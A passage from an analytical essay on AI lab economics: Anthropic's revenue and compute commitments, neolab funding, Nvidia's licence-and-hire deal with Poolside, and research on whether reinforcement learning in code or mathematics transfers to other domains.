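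Patel asked why Amodei doesn't buy far more compute if he expects AI equal to "a country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei answered that he is much surer of the technology than of how soon the revenue will follow. Anthropic's annualised revenue, the latest month's multiplied by twelve, was around $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing about tenfold a year. Two more such years would bring it to $1 trillion. But if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Growing fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or reaching tenfold growth a year late, would also bankrupt it. He preferred to risk having too little compute for his customers.

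Later events support his caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. Sustained for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by about 35 and the second by a little under five. A company that ordered compute in June expecting the spring's growth to last would soon have been in serious trouble.

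Buying too little compute was also expensive. Anthropic had to rent extra compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year deals and caused most of its third-quarter operating loss. Amodei's example assumes that a company with too many customers takes computers away from research. Anthropic could also rent more at a high price, so strong demand led to a loss.

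### What Anthropic's investors were buying

Anthropic had nothing to sell when Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded it. Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that they had no idea how or when they would make money.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of Anthropic's first investors. He told the newsletter Big Technology in 2025 that a backer at this stage has "essentially no data", with no revenue, known market or product to assess. He had to judge the people, and thought he was funding "a very interesting research lab". FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, reportedly paid $500 million for 13.56 per cent of Anthropic, which implies the company was already worth about $3.7 billion.

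Amodei's pitch was that his team could build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost, which would lower C in the formula. If customers pay for what a model can do rather than what it cost to build, revenue stays the same and m rises tenfold. The company in the example would earn 20 times its training cost and could easily pay for a successor costing ten times as much. Taken literally, the pitch implied that such a company would soon stop needing investors.

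In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised, of which the company still had $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is small for a company of this size and is reasonable evidence that Anthropic uses capital carefully. But customers' payments covered much of the cost of training its models, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic trains them for a tenth of what its rivals pay.

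Once Anthropic had products, investors could see whether its research worked. Big Technology reports that businesses first noticed the company because of its consumer chatbot, released in July 2023. The company focused on generating code because programmers would quickly adopt a good tool and the tool could speed up Anthropic's model development. Mike Krieger, then its chief product officer, told Kahn that Anthropic would build a product for a particular profession only if it helped with a hard part of general intelligence or accelerated progress towards superhuman AI. He put Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in the second group. He put a financial-services product in the first because building a financial model takes many steps of reasoning.

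Anthropic followed a general-first strategy. It trained a broad model, sold access to it and found that programmers were among its most enthusiastic users. Amodei told Patel that he probably wouldn't have predicted "the specific direction of code". Anthropic's finances therefore show how much a coding product can earn when it is built on a general model. Poolside and Reflection made a somewhat different bet when they started.

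By 2025, Anthropic had revenue to show investors, but investors were still paying mostly for what it might earn later. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed, the venture firm that led a $3.5 billion investment that year, estimated that AI capable of knowledge work could create a market of $15 trillion to $20 trillion. From that, he worked out that buying in at a valuation of $60 billion or $100 billion could give a venture fund the return it wants. While he was completing the deal, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model, at about a fortieth of its rivals' prices. Investors sold shares in AI infrastructure companies, and Nvidia's fell 17 per cent on the Monday, the same day that Lightspeed wired $1 billion.

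In spring 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion, about 44 times its annualised March revenue of $1.4 billion. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it was valued at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The multiple had roughly halved, but buyers were still paying for many years of expected growth.

Investors also got little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by the founders' company, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust that elects a majority of the board. Public shareholders who want profits sooner therefore can't easily force Anthropic to spend less on the next model.

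### Why Anthropic sells to businesses

Anthropic chose business customers over consumers partly for the revenue and partly for the effect on its research. Amodei told Big Technology that a chatbot user may hardly notice if a model's biochemistry improves from undergraduate to graduate level, but a drug company would pay for it. He said selling to businesses "gives a better incentive to develop the models as far as possible."

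He also gave Patel a financial reason: business revenue is more stable than consumer revenue and has better margins, so a company that depends on it can survive a larger mistake in how much compute it orders. In his interview with Kahn, he also argued that selling to consumers encourages developers to compete for attention through advertising.

Business customers seem to reward better models. Aaron Levie, whose company Box buys Anthropic's models, told Big Technology that being six months or a year ahead is a clear advantage, especially in coding. Anthropic doesn't have an app that people open out of habit, so it has to stay ahead or lose customers to a rival. Mowshowitz links its slower third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with competitors', though he also mentions claims that customers use less in the summer. A company with this kind of customer can't rely on sales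 of an old model for long, so it has a strong commercial reason to keep training new ones.

It's less clear that these customers push a company towards general AI. The drug company wants better biochemistry, and the bank wants better spreadsheets. A developer with customers in enough fields may improve the model in all of them, but one that sells only to programmers has no such commercial incentive. Customers also care about price. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, told Kahn that IBM's coding tool needed Claude to satisfy its users, but would probably have been too expensive with Claude alone. Anthropic says that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter of 2026. If a cheaper model becomes good enough, further capability will earn less, and m will fall just as the next model becomes more expensive.

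### What the accounts show in 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic told investors that it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026, according to Kahn. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the company brought in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

Whether Anthropic makes money depends on the measure. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but most of this is an accounting effect. The company had borrowed money that lenders could convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, it had to record a larger debt. Its operating loss, which excludes this effect, was only $1.26 billion. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only one in seven quarters, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Mowshowitz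 calls the company profitable, pointing to $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half. That is too generous for the nine months as a whole, but he is right that the net loss is a poor measure of how the business is doing.

The operating figure is the most useful for the financing problem because it includes the cost of research. Over those nine months, customers paid for about 96 per cent of Anthropic's spending, including the training of new models. This is a much better position than the one Amodei described to Patel, in which the revenue left after serving costs pays for only three-tenths of the next model.

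The gap between revenue and spending now lies in future commitments. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. It owes $447.5 billion of this before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the first twelve months, and the rest by 2045. At the third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's payments, and it also has staff and other costs to pay. The commitments cover serving customers as well as training, so growing sales would pay for part of them. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

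The share sale raised about $81 billion, the most of any company going public. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it did not expect to keep growing at a similar rate and could not promise that revenue would grow at all. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, estimated that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue did not keep up. Amodei had criticised unnamed rivals in February for ordering compute without understanding the risk, but by the autumn Anthropic had made commitments that it could meet comfortably only if it kept growing.

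OpenAI depends more heavily on investors. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. This was 20 per cent below what the company had hoped for, which implies a target of around $62 billion. Revenue had grown by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters. Insiders said it stalled because customers had not increased their spending, after a disappointing reception for the GPT-6.2 model.

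OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter. Its annualised revenue of $50 billion equals $12.5 billion a quarter, so it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI bases annualised revenue partly on a projection of how much customers will use its products. Still, the difference from Anthropic is too large to be due to that method.

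An OpenAI spokesman pointed to fast growth in advertising and new opportunities in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, and Landymore contrasts that focus with OpenAI's "scattershot approach". These explanations are plausible, but a comparison of two companies is weak evidence for them. OpenAI also sells to more than a million businesses, by its own count, and a well-received model could restore its growth.

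### Laboratories with nothing to sell

Amodei told Patel that no company spends all its compute on training because a company without revenue couldn't raise money or make deals for more compute. By that reasoning, laboratories without products should not be able to raise money.

Many AI developers can raise money without a product. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab founded in late 2025, has a couple of dozen staff, no product and no revenue. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the lab raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January. Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $7 billion by August, also has no product yet.

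Investors call such companies neolabs. One count found 29 founded since June 2024, with $23 billion in venture funding between them, and fewer than 35 per cent of the neolabs studied had anything for sale. Another count found more than 40, with over $40 billion in total. The totals depend on which companies qualify, but a company can raise a billion dollars without a product.

It may be necessary for raising much more. By the narrower count, the average neolab has about $800 million, which could pay for one or perhaps a few leading general-purpose systems at hundreds of millions of dollars each. All 29 neolabs together have raised about a third of what Anthropic must pay for its commitments in a single year. Amodei's claim is wrong for a laboratory's first billion dollars, but nobody has disproved it for the hundreds of billions that the largest developers are committing.

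Most neolabs can't afford to compete on size, so many of their investors are betting that size will matter less. Flapping Airplanes is trying to train large models on less data and to use chips more fully by running several kinds of work on them at once. Asher Spector, one of its founders, expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data, so the most successful company will be "the one that can squeeze the most out of the inputs". He argues that getting 10 per cent more from every chip would be very valuable because so much money is going into infrastructure. Anthropic's early pitch also promised to lower C, but Flapping Airplanes has even less to show than Anthropic had then.

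A low chance of success can be enough for these investors. A $6 billion valuation would be fair for a laboratory with a 0.4 per cent chance of matching Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, even if it would otherwise be worth nothing. In practice the chance must be higher, because investors wait years for their money and later fundraising reduces their share. Some also have other reasons to invest. Nvidia has a stake in Flapping Airplanes, and Rojas suggests that cheaper training could bring more customers for its chips.

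### DeepSeek sells cheaply and puts research first

DeepSeek has products, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly treats them as secondary. *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026) describes his remarks at a July meeting with investors, based on a transcript that circulated afterwards rather than a company announcement. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek was not competing for consumer traffic or business revenue and did not want to become the next ByteDance or Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies. He ranked video and 3D generation low because he considered them useful but not central to intelligence.

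But he made coding agents a priority because they could improve both DeepSeek's products and its research. DeepSeek, a research-first company, therefore partly agrees with the code-first start-ups, though sales are not its reason.

Liang also reportedly said that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of hardware in about ten months instead of maximising profit. Even at those prices, a $1 million machine would bring in $1.2 million a year, and its earnings after the tenth month could go towards electricity, staff and research. This works only if customers keep the machine busy and prices stay steady, and AI prices have been falling quickly. But if DeepSeek can run its models this cheaply, it can put research first and still have customers pay for some of it. It also began with a wealthy backer, the Chinese hedge fund High Flyer, so it didn't need to impress venture investors with early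 sales.

### How long investors will wait

Most neolabs are less than three years old, so there is little evidence about how long they can last without sales. OpenAI, an older lab, was selling a product less than five years after its founding.

Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in its first round at a valuation of $12 billion, then released a product called Tinker and a model called Inkling. According to Rojas, its annualised revenue had reportedly passed $100 million by September 2026. That is less than 1 per cent of the valuation, so investors are still paying mainly for what they expect the company to discover. Even Safe Superintelligence may be close to releasing a product.

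A laboratory without a product doesn't have to explain falling sales to investors, which may make its first few years easier. But its investors must judge research they often can't see, and they may all lose confidence at once if a well-known laboratory fails or money becomes scarce. Revenue doesn't remove this risk. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target, according to a Financial Times report that Landymore cites.

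## Why scarce researchers gather around one product

When Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic, he had little to judge except its founders. Most young AI companies are in the same position, so they depend on persuading the right people to join. Founders who start with one product can argue that they will attract these people. Few researchers have trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and they tend to choose employers by mission, colleagues and compute, so a company that aims at general AI can recruit people who would turn down an ordinary software firm. Concentrating on one domain lets a small team match much larger laboratories there. If the domain is programming, the team also knows the work well enough to build, judge and use the product.

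### What brings researchers to a company

The argument applies to people like Reflection's founders. Ioannis Antonoglou helped create AlphaGo, and Misha Laskin worked on Gemini at Google DeepMind. They could have stayed at one of the largest laboratories, and it seems unlikely that either would leave to make a slightly better code editor.

Competition for such researchers became very expensive in 2025. In June, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Within weeks, Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. Lucas Beyer, who also moved, denied receiving a bonus of that size. It is unclear how much the money mattered in these moves, because Meta also offered an ambitious goal and a very large supply of chips.

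The venture firm SignalFire has better evidence that researchers care about more than pay. Its *State of Talent Report* (2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Both companies paid well and had plenty of compute, so mission and colleagues probably explain part of the difference. But Anthropic's shares were also gaining value quickly, so money may explain part of it too.

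Poolside mostly stayed out of this competition. In Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a podcast interview from July 2026, co-founder Eiso Kant said the company at first decided not to hire researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, because it expected a talent war there. It looked instead in places like Seattle, Serbia, Taiwan and Singapore, and let people work remotely. The founders hadn't come from a leading laboratory either. Jason Warner had been GitHub's chief technology officer, and Kant had spent about four years and $12 million of investors' money on Sourced, a failed start-up that trained language models on code before almost anyone wanted them.

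Kant thinks people exaggerate how rare the necessary skill is. He calls model building "90% engineering", since researchers spend most of their time writing code and looking at data. He says one Poolside engineer became a serious reinforcement learning researcher in about six months. If he is right, a company can train many of the researchers it needs.

Kant's experience at Poolside suggests that this is slow. When the company had about five employees, they spent three weeks on a single fault in the optimiser, the part of the training software that decides how far to adjust the model. The company took about a year and a half to learn to run its experiments rigorously, and Kant gives some of the credit to experienced hires, such as a head of applied research who had worked on language models at Yandex, the Russian internet company. Poolside needed three years to reach the model it was about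 to release. Meanwhile, the cost of competing rose enormously, so the delay may have outweighed what the company saved on salaries.

Kant said that extremely few of the people Poolside hired had left. He also offered recruits an unusually large share of the work, since fewer than 70 people had built the latest model. This is some evidence that a goal and good colleagues can keep a team together at a company with much less compute than its rivals.

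### How far a small team can get

Poolside's researchers and about 35 engineers ran 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month, or very roughly 140 to 290 per researcher. They could do this because of a system they call the Model Factory, which covers every stage from collecting raw data to testing the finished model.

Many developers prepare a complete data set and copy it to every computer in a cluster before they begin training. If someone finds a mistake in the data, they have to repeat much of this work. Poolside's Model Factory streams data into training as the model needs it, so training can start while the software is still preparing later data. Researchers can change how much data comes from each source by editing a setting. The system also keeps every version of the data and code, so they can repeat a run from two years ago exactly and see which change caused a result. Poolside used to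 spend about six months on each model. More recently, it took one of its small Laguna models from the start of training to release in five weeks, and Laguna S 2.1 in eight.

On some benchmarks, Laguna S 2.1 beat a model nearly ten times its size from Thinking Machines Lab, which had raised four times as much in its first round as Poolside raised in 2024. This is a strong result for a small team, but weaker than the talent argument implies. Kant said that Poolside was not at the frontier. By concentrating on code and putting off work such as audio, the company became competitive among open-weight models, but the largest laboratories stayed ahead even at programming.

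Very little of the Model Factory is specific to code. Its tools for streaming data, repeating experiments and testing models would be just as useful to a developer working on law or medicine, which helps explain why another company later wanted the system.

### A tool that its makers use all day

The best example of programmers building for themselves comes from Anthropic, which started with a general model. Its staff used Claude Code before its customers did. Amodei told Patel that around the beginning of 2025 he thought models had become good enough at coding to noticeably speed up an AI company's own research. To use them this way, engineers needed a harness, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Amodei encouraged staff to experiment but didn't require any particular tool. Claude Code, which he thinks was originally named Claude CLI, spread quickly within the company.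 He regarded its many hundreds of internal users as at least partly representative of programmers elsewhere, and concluded that Anthropic should release it.

Boris Cherny, who created the tool, dates its origin a little earlier. In Gergely Orosz's *How Claude Code is built* (2025), Cherny describes a September 2024 prototype that ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and could report what music he was playing. It became much more useful once he let it work with files. He gave colleagues a usable version that November, and by the fifth day half of Anthropic's engineers were using it. Amodei gives management's encouragement a larger role than Cherny does, but both say that staff took up the tool before Anthropic decided to sell it.

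Amodei thinks Anthropic launched a coding product and "didn't launch a pharmaceutical company" because its own engineers could use the product and give feedback. He trained in biology, but Anthropic had none of the resources needed to develop drugs. An engineer who noticed a weakness in Claude Code in the morning could report it to the people responsible that afternoon. Amodei says this feedback mattered most at the beginning, before the tool had millions of outside users.

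Using a product all day doesn't make someone a reliable judge of it. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got less done. AI researchers are also unusual customers, who will put up with a terminal and can fix what a model breaks. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, Cherny's answer was to develop the model's coding skills first, test products with technical customers and only then offer them more widely. That works if programmers run into roughly the same problems as other people will.

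### How a buyer takes the people and leaves the product

If most of a company's value lies in a hundred people who know how to run one system, a richer company can easily take that value by hiring them, without buying the company.

In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer first pays to license the start-up's technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, which, as Forkast explains, means the start-up still owns the technology and can license it to others. The buyer then offers jobs to the staff it wants, often including the founders. The start-up can pass the licence fee on to its investors, giving them a payout much like one from a sale. The start-up continues to operate with its product, customers and remaining staff, and the buyer may also take a small stake in it. BusinessCloud gives "reverse-acquihire" as an informal name for these deals. In an ordinary acquihire, the buyer purchases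 the whole company to get its employees.

The buyer gets the team quickly and doesn't have to run a product it may not want. It can also avoid the competition review that buying the company might trigger. Some lawmakers object that this is simply a way around merger rules, according to 杨 in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*, a Chinese financial news report. Their objection has merit, because a rival can stop competing to build leading models without anyone buying it.

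*‘Coming from Behind’. Cognition, ElevenLabs & Amazon AWS. ARD #158* (Parekh, 2026) traces the practice to Microsoft's $650 million deal with Inflection in 2024. Amazon and Google made similar deals that year.

| Start-up | First product | Buyer | Who left | What the start-up did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Pi, a personal chatbot | Microsoft, March 2024 | Two of three founders and most staff | Turned to business customers |
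| Adept | An agent for office software | Amazon, June 2024 | The chief executive, other founders and much of the team | Continued with agents |
| Character.AI | Chatbots that play characters | Google, August 2024 | Both founders and some researchers | Kept its app and relied more on other companies' models |
| Covariant | Software for warehouse robots | Amazon, August 2024 | Three founders and about a quarter of staff | Continued to serve warehouses |
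| Windsurf | A code editor | Google, July 2025 | Founders and some researchers | Sold the rest of the company to Cognition |

The products in the table survived better than their developers' larger ambitions. Adept wanted to build both general intelligence and an agent for businesses, but said that continuing with both would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for models. Its founders had attracted talented people with a large goal, and when they couldn't afford to pursue it, those people were the company's most valuable asset.

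Windsurf shows that a company can still be worth a lot after losing key researchers. OpenAI had tried to buy it, but Parekh writes that the deal collapsed because Microsoft would have had rights to Windsurf's technology under its agreement with OpenAI. Google then paid $2.4 billion, about thirty times Windsurf's annualised revenue, for the technology, the founders and part of the research team. Cognition bought the rest of the company. By September 2026, investors valued Cognition at $48 billion, and it had annualised revenue of about $900 million. The case suggests that a product without its researchers needs a new owner more than a new idea, although Windsurf's product explains only part of Cognition's success because Cognition already had its own team and coding agent.

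### What Nvidia bought from Poolside

In October 2025, Poolside was trying to raise $2 billion. *Nvidia may pour $1 billion into Poolside as part of $2B mega-round* (Çıtak, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia, already a shareholder, planned to contribute $500 million, and up to $1 billion if Poolside raised the rest. The round would have valued the company at $12 billion, four times its previous valuation.

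Poolside needed $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips that was due to start running in January. In a letter to investors quoted by Latent Space, the company says it had six weeks to raise the money. It didn't raise it in time and lost the cluster.

Nvidia agreed to a very different deal in August 2026. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, sets out the terms, which come from the same letter:

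- Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory.
- It offers jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff.
- It invests $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, which would give it about 7.7 per cent of the company.
- Poolside's founders stay, and the company continues to operate independently.

The 109 people who received offers from Nvidia had worked on the Laguna models, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*. In July Kant had counted fewer than 115 researchers and engineers, including himself, so the offers went to almost everyone who built the models. They would work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of open-weight models, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. At Poolside the founders stayed and many employees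 left, the reverse of most earlier deals of this kind.

The letter says the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". It is not an acquisition, because Nvidia owns only a small share and Poolside can still use its software or license it to someone else. The claim that it is not an acquihire is harder to accept. In the July interview, Kant compared the Model Factory to Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer. He said someone who had been there from the start and seen every decision could rebuild it, but a visitor who walked in today would have no chance. By that reasoning, the Model Factory is worth much less without the people who made it, and most of them now have offers from Nvidia.

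Poolside also plans to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027, so the largest payment in its history won't go toward the compute it lacked. The $1 billion investment might, but it is half of what the company needed for the cluster it lost.

The $12 billion valuation is doubtful. Nvidia had made two similar deals before. *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia* (Shibu, 2025) describes one, in which Nvidia spent more than $900 million to hire the chief executive and other staff of Enfabrica, a chip start-up it had invested in two years earlier, and to license its technology. In the other, Nvidia paid $20 billion for the technology and leading engineers of Groq, another chip company. Dina notes that investors later valued the rest of Groq at $3.5 billion, about a sixth of what Nvidia had paid. At the same ratio, the rest of Poolside would be worth about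 $1 billion. Its founders may have a plan that justifies the higher valuation, but they say they are not ready to share it.

### A failed route or a valuable team

Poolside didn't reach general AI, and its coding product never paid for a model that might have done so. The letter describes the company as "directionally correct in a race where capital requirements went vertical". It estimates that Poolside could have rivalled the best current models with 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s, but that next year's models will need far more than ten times as many. The cluster of 40,000 that Poolside lost would have let it catch up for a while, but it would then have faced an even larger funding gap.

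The founders have also changed their minds about software. In the letter, they distinguish problems that a more intelligent model can solve by itself, such as building software or doing accounts, from those that also require real-world experiments, such as curing cancer. They predict that AI for software and accounts will become a cheap commodity and that most of the value will come from scientific discovery. Poolside had chosen programming as the fastest path to AGI, so this is a considerable retreat from programming as a business, even if the founders still think it was the right way to train a model.

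None of this shows that code was the wrong domain to start with. Gear Live reads the letter as describing a company that was technically on the right track but ran out of money. Founders have an incentive to blame the cost of chips instead of their own research when they write to investors, so their account alone is weak evidence. Laguna S 2.1's results support it to some extent, because a team with the wrong technical approach would be unlikely to beat a much larger model. But those results are little evidence of whether practice on code would eventually have produced general AI.

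The product worked very well as a way to assemble a team. Nvidia's licence fee alone was twice Poolside's earlier valuation of $3 billion, or about $55 million for each person who received an offer. In October, Nvidia had been willing to invest at most $1 billion. Ten months later, it agreed to spend $7 billion. Nvidia wants to build open models that can compete with China's DeepSeek and Kimi, so it evidently believes that a coding company's people and tools will be useful for a broader purpose.

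That figure partly reflects Nvidia's business. Gear Live points out that good models that run best on Nvidia's chips help it sell more chips. Nvidia could therefore profit from the deal even if Nemotron never became the best model. A developer without chips to sell might have paid much less for the same team.

The talent argument was therefore right that a difficult goal and a single product can attract capable people and make them productive. But it depended on those people staying until the company reached the goal, and Poolside couldn't ensure that without compute. Nvidia could offer them plenty of chips and let them keep working with nearly all of their colleagues. They may well continue their work on broader models there, which would matter to anyone who cares only whether general AI arrives. Kant also cared who builds it. He had said in July that he would rather live in a world with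 100 companies making foundation models than one with five, even if Poolside were among the five.

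## Experiments on whether skill in one domain carries over to others

Poolside's people and software proved useful for a broader model, but its founders had also promised that a model that mastered programming would get better at other work. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this idea by training a model on one kind of task and measuring how its performance on others changes. They have found plenty of transfer from one coding task to another, and a fair amount between code, mathematics and logic puzzles. There is much less evidence of transfer to work such as law and medicine, which general AI would also have to do.

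The idea came from pretraining, where researchers noticed before 2025 that models trained on a lot of code often did better on reasoning tests unrelated to programming. Developers still act on this. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi increased the share of code late in its model's pretraining, partly to improve logical reasoning. The code-first start-ups expect reinforcement learning on coding tasks to have a similar effect.

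### How to measure transfer

Researchers train a model on domain A only, test it on domain B before and after, and subtract:

transfer from A to B = score on B after training on A − score on B before training

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 12,000 programming problems and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The instruction-tuned version, which had already learned from examples how to follow requests, improved by 3.0 points, from 69.0 to 72.0 per cent. The base version, which came straight from pretraining, fell by 5.6 points, from 56.4 to 50.8 per cent.

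A model can score higher without becoming more skilled if it learns to lay out its answers so that the grading program can find them. Li and colleagues tested for this in models they had trained on logic puzzles, changing only the standard wording around each question. The instruction-tuned model scored 73.2 per cent on MATH500 with the wording used in training, but 1.8 per cent with the usual wording for Qwen models.

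A large gain from a score near zero therefore deserves suspicion. In Zebra puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Training on code raised the base model's score on them from 0.3 to 31.2 per cent, but the instruction-tuned version scored 31.5 without this training. The base model could probably solve many of these puzzles already and was failing to give its answers in the expected form. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about working out who is lying, training on code lowered the base model's score from 17.9 to 13.9 per cent, so Li and colleagues' average gain of 13.5 points from code to puzzles comes entirely from Zebra.

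*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports another gain that is hard to interpret. A small model scored 10.7 per cent on GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, and 19.6 per cent after training on mathematics. Both scores are below the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing, so the gain is very weak evidence that training on mathematics improved the model's scientific reasoning.

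Recall of test answers is harder to rule out, because a model may have seen the questions during pretraining. Subtracting its score from before the training removes only the answers it could already produce, and training in another domain may help it recall answers it had partly memorised. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models improved at mathematics even though the rewards were random or wrong. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so the models must already have had some ability that almost any training would bring out. The effect is strongest in Qwen models, which most transfer experiments use.

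Researchers can reduce these problems by using tests written after the training data, or by comparing several training domains with one another instead of only with the untrained model. They can also repeat the experiment, since some tests have few questions. The AIME 2024 mathematics competition has 30, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to the score.

### Mathematics, code and logic puzzles

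Most experiments from 2025 test transfer between moderately similar domains. Mathematics, programming exercises and logic puzzles cover different subjects, but each gives the model a short, complete problem with an answer that a program can check. A contract dispute is long and incompletely specified, and a program can't check its resolution.

Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and puzzles, with roughly 8,000 to 20,000 examples per domain. They conclude that mathematics helps with puzzles but hurts coding. Their results support the claim about puzzles fairly well. Training on mathematics raised the instruction-tuned model's score on Knights and Knaves from 10.1 to 26.9 per cent, although its score on Zebra fell by about seven points.

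Whether mathematics training harms coding depends heavily on the data and the test. One of the mathematics sets, DeepScaleR, contains ordinary competition problems. After training on it, the base model improved from 70.1 to 82.0 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but fell from 64.8 to 39.2 on MBPP, a very similar set. A real loss of programming skill should have lowered both scores. The other mathematics set, CountDown, repeats a single game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on it reduced the HumanEval score to 23.8. Mathematics training in general may therefore do little harm to coding, even though training on thousands of rounds of one number game does a lot.

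Training on code helped the instruction-tuned model on four of the five mathematics and puzzle tests, but lowered the base model's score on all but Zebra. Li and colleagues think the rigid structure of the programming data made the base model's answers in other subjects harder to extract. The instruction-tuned model's result is more useful for judging a company like Poolside, because developers don't sell base models. But that model gained only 3 points on MATH500, 7 on Knights and Knaves and less than 1 on Zebra.

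Training on mathematics, code and puzzles together produced the largest overall improvement. A base model trained this way averaged 56.6 per cent across the three domains, compared with 35.8 per cent after training on code alone. It lost some skill at puzzles, but it did much better than any model that relied on transfer from code.

Cheng and colleagues extended the comparison to six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. They trained base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. They continued each run until scores stopped rising, so that every model had time to learn the expected form of answer. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains, while scores in logic, simulation and tables mostly improved only after training in the same domain. Models of both sizes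 showed a similar pattern.

The simulation result casts doubt on the code-first companies' strategy. In these tasks, the model reads a short program and predicts its output without running it. Practice at writing programs should help if it teaches a model how programs behave, but only direct practice at predicting output helped much. If skill at writing code can fail to carry over to reading code, a company can't safely assume that it will carry over to accounting.

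The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems, its score on AIME, a mathematics test, rose from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent, but its score on HumanEval, a coding test, was 73.1 instead of 82.3. A developer that keeps raising the difficulty to stay ahead in its first domain may therefore lose some of the transfer to other domains. Cheng and colleagues also found that training on a mix of all six domains matched or beat training on one alone, although the mixed set had six times as many examples.

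Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found larger transfer in *REASONING GYM*. They built a library of more than 100 programs that generate fresh problems and check the answers, so a model can't have memorised the exact questions. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller instruction-tuned model, on algorithmic tasks such as searching and optimising, its algebra score rose from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent and its geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2 per cent, averaged over three runs. This is encouraging for the code-first companies, because much of what a program does is follow a procedure.

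But training on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, even though it hardly got better at games. It had little new gaming skill to carry over, so some of the gain must come from reinforcement learning in general, perhaps from working more carefully or answering in the right form. Training on the library's mathematics problems also raised Qwen's score on an outside mathematics test by 9.7 points, but raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B, a similar-sized model from Meta, by only 1.1. This difference fits the evidence that Qwen models improve at mathematics with almost any training.

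### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested far transfer more directly in *Breaking Barriers*. Their 16 benchmarks include mathematics and code, as well as legal, financial and medical questions. The professional questions require knowledge and interpretation, and the steps to an answer are less fixed than in mathematics or code.

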